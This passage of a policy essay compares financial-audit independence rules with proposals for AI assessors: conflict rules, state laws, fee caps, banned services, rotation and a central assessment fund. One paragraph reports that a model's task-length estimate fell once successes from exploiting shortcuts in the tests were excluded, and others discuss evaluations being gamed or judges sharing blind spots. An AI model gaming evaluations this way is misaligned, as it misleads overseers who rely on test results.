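The second comparison matters most for deciding who should choose the auditor. If the regulator's choice made auditors more independent, appointed auditors should have done better than those chosen by clients, given the same experience of the client. They did so only where they worked harder, so much of the overall improvement may have come from a new auditor and extra hours. The last comparison suggests that the fall in quality after an appointment ended may be the usual effect of starting again with a new firm, rather than evidence that the regulator's choice had helped.

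One reason not to dismiss the regulator's role is that the scheme may also improve audits at companies that still choose their own auditors. These companies and their auditors know that within six years someone else will choose the auditor, and the auditors may be stricter now to avoid embarrassment later. If so, comparing these companies with those whose auditors are chosen for them understates the scheme's effect.

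South Korea also changed less than the Gujarat experiment did, because a Korean company still pays its appointed auditor directly and nobody routinely repeats the audit.

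## Proposed rules for AI assessors, and how they would work

AI companies mostly choose and pay their assessors, as companies do in financial auditing, but the market for assessing AI is young enough to change. Several groups have proposed rules for it. Many of the people behind these proposals work for assessors, which would have to follow the rules and would also be paid to do the assessments.

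### Outside audits and an overseer of auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes outside audits of companies whose AI is no more than a year behind the best. Auditors would see confidential material such as incident reports and decision logs, and could interview staff. Several of the 48 co-authors work for organizations likely to do such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, or for AIUC, which certifies and insures agents.

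The proposed conflict rules borrow heavily from financial auditing:

- Lead auditors may not directly own shares in the company they audit, and other members of the team must disclose any they own.
- Payment may not depend on the result.
- Audit firms must not rely heavily on one client, and must keep audits strictly apart from consulting.
- People who move between an auditor and a company it audits, in either direction, must first wait out a cooling-off period.

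The rule on shares is looser for junior members because many experts on frontier AI own shares in the companies, and excluding them all could leave too few auditors. If a long cooling-off period would also leave too few auditors, a recent employee could do a narrow technical task under a lead auditor from outside the company.

Brundage and colleagues consider a company's internal audit team too dependent to give outsiders credible assurance on its own. They acknowledge that banning payment that depends on an audit's result isn't enough, because an auditor may still fear losing future work or access. They want progress by the end of 2026 towards payment that doesn't come directly from the audited company, but they don't recommend a particular model because there is so little evidence about which would work.

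The proposed "auditor of auditors" would be a non-profit modelled on the PCAOB. It would set standards, inspect auditors and revoke the credentials of bad ones, and it might have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. A government would approve its standards, but the non-profit could pay more than government salaries. Several governments could appoint and remove board members, many of whom would come from outside both the AI and auditing industries. All this needs legislation, and until it passes, the plan relies on customers, investors and insurers to insist on credible auditors.

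Some assessors have already agreed on their own standard. METR, Transluce, SecureBio and others founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025, and Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* announced a new standard for the launch, now called AEF-1. SecureBio, which tests whether models could help someone cause biological harm, co-wrote the standard. To follow it, SecureBio says it chooses its own methods, controls its analysis and accepts no money that depends on the result. In its public reports, it discloses who paid, which versions of the model it could test, and whether its access was good enough. A developer may ask it to remove confidential business information but not unfavourable results, and SecureBio states whether any redaction affects its conclusions.

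These terms protect an assessor's freedom to report but don't remove its incentive to please a client. SecureBio still takes money from some for-profit companies to cover its costs, and it discloses this.

### Licensed private verifiers

American legislators have mostly preferred to license private assessors, often called independent verification organisations. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) lists the laws and bills as of October 2026. The table shows the state laws and bills, except for a Virginia law that only orders a study.

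| State measure | Status | Who must have an assessment | What it does about assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Signed September 2026 | Nobody | The state designates verifiers that show expertise, independence and documented methods |
| California AB 1405 | Signed September 2026 | Nobody | AI auditors must register by 2029 |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Passed May 2026 | Nobody | A pilot approves up to five verifiers, and companies that pass can use this as evidence in civil cases |
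| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Large frontier developers, every year from 2028 | Auditors must be competent and financially independent of frontier companies |
| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced December 2025 | Nobody | Verifiers can apply for a licence, which the state can revoke if they lose their independence |

None of these measures would require the bank to have its payments agent tested, although it could volunteer under some of them. Kalkar and colleagues criticise lawmakers for concentrating on frontier developers and catastrophic risks and neglecting the organisations that use AI. They too have an interest, since the evaluation organisations they work for could gain from a wider market.

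California's laws deal with conflicts most directly. AB 1405 bars auditors from seeking a job with a company while auditing it, and from auditing a company if a financial, business or other tie would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, according to the summary on CalMatters. Under SB 813, the state must account for conflicts of interest in its procedures for acting against verifiers, according to the text on GovBuddy. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that from 2029, anyone carrying out an AI audit needed for compliance with state law must be registered.

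OpenAI supported both laws, but BSA, the software industry's trade association, opposed them. In its comments on SB 813, BSA argued that the state should first decide where it needs independent verification, and that the bill set few objective minimum qualifications for verifiers. The second objection is serious, because a weak assessor could mislead customers more with a state designation than without one.

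An earlier version of the bill would have shielded companies from some lawsuits if a private certifier had approved their AI. This would have given companies a strong reason to look for a lenient certifier. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, also had a conflict of interest. The California Senate Judiciary Committee noted that Fathom hoped to become one of those certifiers.

Illinois now requires audits of AI developers, but there are few auditors to hire. Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, says the law describes a profession that doesn't exist. If the developer pays for the audit, someone will also have to decide how large a fee an auditor can accept and still be "financially independent".

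Two federal proposals would require similar assessments of frontier AI twice a year. One of them, a discussion draft from June 2026, would protect verifiers from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. Brundage and colleagues explain that auditors may refuse the riskiest work without some protection, because the damage from a frontier model could far exceed their fees. But fear of lawsuits is one of the likelier reasons financial auditors resist pressure from clients, and broad immunity would weaken that fear among AI auditors.

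### Governments and insurers

A government assessor doesn't depend on fees from the companies it assesses. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that the UK's AI Security Institute had over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding, and that its American counterpart had substantially fewer people. If two people needed a month to test one agent, 100 staff doing nothing else could test 600 agents a year. Governments could therefore examine the most dangerous models, but probably not every bank's payments agent.

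Governments have interests too, such as attracting AI companies. Kalkar and colleagues would consider keeping even the body that licenses assessors outside government, to protect it from political changes and salary limits. The government institutes also expect to rely on outside evaluators. In July 2026, their ten-member network, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, published its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document*, which calls third-party evaluators crucial to trusted adoption of advanced AI.

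An insurer could pay for the assessment instead. Brundage and colleagues consider this promising because an insurer loses money when it underestimates a risk. For example, an insurer might charge the bank $100,000 a year for a policy worth up to $5 million. If the chance of a full claim is 1%, the insurer expects to pay out $50,000 a year. An undiscovered fault that raises the chance to 4% would increase that to $200,000, so a $20,000 test to find it would be well worth the money.

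But the insurer pays only up to the policy limit, so it has little reason to care whether a fault could cost the bank $5 million or $50 million. It also needs an accurate assessment only for its own use, and could charge the bank more without telling the bank's customers why. If it also issues a public certificate, it has the conflicts already described at AIUC.

### The case for internal assessment

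Frontier developers mostly want their own staff to lead assessments of their models. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), their industry body, describes a process in which internal teams assess what a model can do and whether its safeguards are adequate. In this process, outsiders can confirm the results or add expertise where appropriate.

Speed is a good argument for having internal staff test models. According to Kalkar and colleagues, leading AI companies release a new model about every two months. An outside audit that takes three months to arrange and finish could describe a model the company has already replaced. Internal staff can start testing before the model is complete.

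Assessors also need expertise, because a badly set up test can miss what an agent can do. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a British government test of hacking ability in which models did up to 59% better when they could process ten times as much text. An insider is more likely to know which setup to use. OpenAI has a reason to want a say in how outsiders test the models it sells, but its advice on reporting the setup would help any reader.

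The same document also shows what outsiders can contribute. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. When human reviewers excluded successes that came from exploiting shortcuts in the tests, the estimate fell to about six hours.

The argument from access is weaker because developers decide who gets access and in what form, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out. A company can't reasonably refuse outsiders the information they need and then cite their ignorance as a reason to do the assessment itself. But a deployer may not have that information to give. The bank, for example, doesn't have the AI company's training records.

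Kalkar and colleagues accept that internal tests, or proof that a company follows its industry's existing rules, can sometimes be enough. A model used both to draft emails and to screen job applicants might need an outside assessor only for the screening. They want lawmakers to decide which uses need one, because assessors would otherwise be deciding how much work to give themselves. The criteria could include how severe and reversible the harm could be.

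### Assessors who want rules for the White House Accord

The White House Accord calls for outside assessments but doesn't define who may do them, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) calls this a critical gap, because two developers could both keep the promise with assessments of very different quality. The article discloses that Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assessments. Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, another audit firm, also wants rules. According to the summary of his commentary, *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), they would protect careful auditors "from being undercut" by those who don't do the work properly.

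Both firms would gain from rules that keep out cheaper rivals, but they are right about the gap. Their interest matters more in the details of the rules. A rule based on accreditation would favour established firms such as Schellman, while one based on research skill would favour METR. Desai says neither background automatically qualifies someone to assess a whole AI system.

Desai wants assessors to disclose commercial ties before they start, use defined criteria and face independent quality reviews, but warns that small developers may not be able to afford a demanding process. Desai also thinks a firm deserves scrutiny if it helped design the controls it assesses. This concern could apply to Schellman's own guidance for companies seeking AIUC-1 certificates.

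### A 15% cap on fees from one client

Under a 15% fee-dependency cap, no client may supply more than 15% of an assessor's income. If all its clients pay the same amount, the assessor needs at least seven, because each client would supply 16.7% of its income if there were six and 14.3% if there were seven. Under a 10% cap, it needs at least ten.

An assessor that worked only for the six companies in the Accord would break the 15% cap whatever it charged, because the largest of six clients always supplies at least a sixth (about 16.7%) of the total income. If each company paid $1 million, the assessor would need $667,000 from other clients to meet the 15% cap, or $4 million to meet a 10% cap. If one company paid $3 million, the assessor would need a total income of at least $20 million to meet the 15% cap. Brundage and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest that frontier AI may need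 a higher limit.

An assessor of ordinary deployers can meet the cap more easily. If it tests agents for 40 banks and shops at $50,000 each, it gets 2.5% of its income from each client. But it would have exceeded the cap until it had seven clients, so a strict rule could stop new firms from starting. A grace period of a few years would help, and the financial rules already allow for one because they take effect only when a client exceeds the limit for several years in a row.

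The cap's effect depends on which income counts, as well as on the percentage. Suppose an assessor earns $6 million equally from six AI companies and adds $4 million of consulting for other businesses. Each AI company's share falls from 16.7% to 10%, but the assessor still depends on those six for all its assessment work. Large accounting firms could meet the cap most easily, and they also have the most other services to sell. Counting only income from assessments would close this loophole.

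Even a well-designed cap on fees doesn't address an assessor's dependence on access. An assessor that takes no money from a developer can still lose its work if the developer denies it access. The firm with 40 clients could have this problem if all their agents ran on one AI company's model and the firm needed that company's help to test them. The firm could at least disclose how much of its work depends on each AI company.

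The forum post *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem* proposes that no single funder should be indispensable to an evaluator, and that AI companies should hold no seats on its board. Taken literally, the funding rule would exclude an assessor that gets all its income from a central fund. A cap on the share of income from any one source could avoid this by treating the companies an assessor examines as the sources, rather than whoever sends the payment.

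### Which services to ban

Kalkar and colleagues say assessors should not sell advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate. A ban for agents has to be more specific, because testing an agent is hard to distinguish from improving it. The rules in the table are one way to apply the principle to the bank's agent.

| What the assessor might sell the bank | Problem | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|
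| Tests it builds and runs itself | None beyond the ordinary fee | Allow |
| A tool that lets the bank run the assessor's tests | The engineers can tune the agent to pass, and the assessor is less likely to notice what its tool misses | Ban for tests used in the assessment |
| Repairs to faults it has found | It would later judge its own repairs | Ban |
| Advice on payment limits | It would later judge its own advice | Ban |
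| An explanation of how certification works | Little, if it gives everyone the same explanation | Allow |
| Insurance against the agent's mistakes | It wants to sell the policy, but also to avoid claims | Let an insurer commission tests, but not issue the certificate |

The ban on repairs raises the question of how much an assessor may tell the bank about a fault. Kalkar and colleagues propose that it describe the problem and the evidence needed to show that the bank has fixed it. Brundage and colleagues would also include recommendations for fixing it. Recommendations are more useful to the bank, but they bring back some self-review even if the assessor charges nothing for them. For example, an assessor that recommends rejecting any new account number that arrives by email may not think to test what happens when a fraudster telephones instead.

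Sarbanes-Oxley doesn't include insurance among the services it names, which leaves a gap in the financial rules. A blanket ban on assessors selling insurance would stop AIUC from offering both certificates and policies, and would remove the incentive to assess carefully that comes from paying for one's own mistakes. A milder rule would let an insurer issue certificates if it published how much of the risk it keeps and how many certified companies buy a policy.

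Under any ban, the bank has to pay the next assessor to learn what the firm that repaired the agent already knows. Small specialists may also be unable to stay in business on assessments alone, which would leave the bank with fewer firms to choose from.

### What should rotate

In financial auditing, either the firm or the partner in charge rotates. An AI assessment also uses a set of tests and often a model that judges the results, and these can become stale for different reasons.

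**The firm.** The number of firms a company needs depends on how long each may serve and how long it must then stay away:

minimum number of firms = 1 + (years away ÷ years of service, rounded up)

The EU's audit rule lets a firm serve for up to ten years and then bars it for four, so a company can comply by alternating between two firms. If the limit were three years with the same gap, the company would need three firms, and if it were one year, it would need five. All of them must be competent and free of other conflicts.

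That could be difficult at the frontier. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues estimated that non-profits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff dedicated to testing the safety of frontier AI. METR had roughly 21 to 50 employees and Apollo Research 15 to 20. METR's team at Anthropic had six people. Teams of that size at all six of the Accord's companies would need 36 people, about twice Apollo's staff.

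Assessors aren't interchangeable. Apollo mainly tests for deception and SecureBio for biological risks, so replacing one with the other would leave a gap rather than bring a fresh view of the same problem. A lead auditor could hire specialists as subcontractors, but the same specialists might then stay when the lead auditor is replaced. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academic researchers to enlarge the pool of assessors. The shortage is probably less severe for ordinary agents, since many security firms already know how to test whether a forged email can fool a company.

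Changing the lead assessor is cheaper than changing firms and keeps the firm's knowledge, but a firm of 15 may have only one or two people who can lead a difficult assessment. It also does little about friendships across the field, because the new lead may know the same people as the old one. Kalkar and colleagues cite a Center for Democracy & Technology report which found that evaluators and employees of frontier companies often share social networks and views about AI risk.

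The bank's engineers will learn from past test results, and may end up with an agent that catches the assessor's forged invoices and few others. SecureBio deals with a similar problem by keeping some tests private and comparing a model's scores on those with its scores on the rest. If the bank's agent catches 98 of 100 old forgeries but only 80 of 100 new ones, the engineers may have fitted it to the old tests, or the new forgeries may be harder. To find out which, the assessor can try both sets on an agent whose builders have seen neither.

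Replacing every test each year would make it impossible to tell whether the agent had improved. The assessor can keep some old tests for comparison and base its verdict on new ones. This costs more than reusing the whole set but doesn't require a new firm.

If an agent moves to a model from the same family as the assessor's AI judge, the assessor should change judges, because the two models may miss the same faults. The new judge may be more lenient, however, so a rise in the pass rate from 90% to 95% of payments may not reflect any change in the agent. To check for this, the assessor can run both judges on the same records for one round and compare their results with careful human grading.

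An agent can change much faster than any of these. If the AI company replaces the model every two months and the assessor tests only once a year, the certified version is in use for at most two months of the year. Brundage and colleagues therefore want certificates that lapse or drop to a lower status when something important changes, with deeper reviews once or twice a year and automatic monitoring in between.

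More frequent testing is expensive unless most of the tests are short. Six full tests a year at $50,000 each would cost $300,000, while one full test and five short ones at $5,000 each would cost $75,000. The short tests might miss a new kind of fault, so the assessor needs to decide in advance which changes to the agent require a full test. According to Brundage and colleagues, the field hasn't yet agreed on which changes those are.

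### How a central fund would pay for testing one agent

Kalkar and colleagues have the most detailed plan for separating payment for assessments from control over them. A compulsory fund would collect fees from companies, choose the assessors and pay them. Frontier AI companies would pay first, and organisations that use AI would contribute as the market grew. If a law required an assessment of the bank's payments agent, for example, the fund would choose and pay the assessor instead of the bank doing so.

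The bank and the AI company that supplies its model would pay their fees into the fund in advance, on a sliding scale. The fund's administrator would invite licensed assessors to bid. Each bid would name the version of the agent, the planned tests and the evidence needed. A committee would reject unqualified bidders before comparing costs. If several bidders qualified, it would rotate the work among them or hold a competition. The bank could object to an assessor that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but it couldn't choose one itself.

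The assessor would then ask the bank for the agent's logs, permissions and complaint records, and the AI company for technical information about the model. An arbitrator would settle disputes over access. If important evidence was still missing, the assessor could report that it couldn't reach a conclusion, so the bank wouldn't pass the assessment by withholding records.

Next, the assessor would send forged invoices to a copy of the agent that couldn't move real money. The fund would pay the assessor in stages, for collecting the data, delivering the evidence and submitting the report. The assessor would earn the same whether the agent passed or failed, and no more for finding extra faults. The bank could fix any faults and ask for a retest, and a separate panel of assessors would examine technical disputes.

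| Party | Part in the assessment | What it sees |
|---|---|---|
| The bank | Pays a fee, supplies records and fixes faults | All findings about its own agent |
| The AI company | Pays a fee and supplies information about the model | Findings about its model, without the bank's secrets |
| The fund's administrator | Collects fees, then chooses and pays the assessor | No findings |
| The oversight body | Licenses assessors and checks their work | The full report and records |
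| The bank's regulator | Decides whether the bank must act | The full report, if action is needed |
| The panel | Reviews disputed findings | The parts in dispute |
| The bank's insurer | Sets the price of a policy | Findings about the agent in use |
| The public, including suppliers | Decide whether to trust the agent | A statement of what the assessor covered, the result and its limits |

Keeping the findings from the administrator stops it from rewarding assessors for a particular verdict. But the administrator is supposed to pay only if the assessor followed the plan, which it can't easily judge without seeing the work, so the oversight body would probably have to confirm that the plan was followed. Kalkar and colleagues place the fund under that body, though with separate governance, so the body might hesitate to criticise an assessor that its own fund had chosen.

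The oversight body would also recheck some assessments, chosen at random or because they were especially important or had drawn complaints. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* explains that an agent may respond differently to the same input, so the results could differ even if the first team saved everything needed for a fair repeat. If the agent pays three of 100 forged invoices in the first test and six in the second, the difference could easily be chance, but chance is a very unlikely explanation if the first team reports none and the second finds 12.

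The second team should repeat some of the first team's tests and add some of its own. Repeating tests shows whether the first team reported its results honestly, which addresses self-interest. New tests show whether the first team missed something that repeating its tests would also miss, such as a forged invoice in the body of an email.

To illustrate what repeat assessments might add to costs, suppose 200 banks each pay the fund $60,000 a year, for a total of $12 million. Assessing one agent at each bank for $45,000 costs $9 million. Repeating a fifth of the assessments, as in Gujarat, costs another $1.8 million and leaves $1.2 million for administration, research and appeals. These prices are invented, and a frontier model would cost far more to test than a payments agent.

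The bank might reasonably object to paying for an assessor it didn't choose and giving that assessor confidential records about its suppliers. Guaranteed work could also make assessors careless, as South Korea found when it assigned every company's auditor. Kalkar and colleagues would use quality reviews to decide who gets future work, but this helps only if the reviewers can recognise a poor assessment. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that most of the necessary institutions don't exist.

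Britain's financial regulator already uses a simpler arrangement. It can order a review of a bank by an outside expert and appoint the expert itself, while the bank pays. For the payments agent, this would let the regulator choose the assessor without a new fund, but the assessor would still bill the bank.

A voluntary fund would also be easier to start. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pool their money and that the Frontier Model Forum recruit the first members and provide the initial capital. This would make an assessor less dependent on any one company, but the industry could still stop paying. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, has a similar weakness. Meta put $130 million into a trust that it can't revoke, but Kalkar and colleagues point out that the board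 still relies on Meta for more money.
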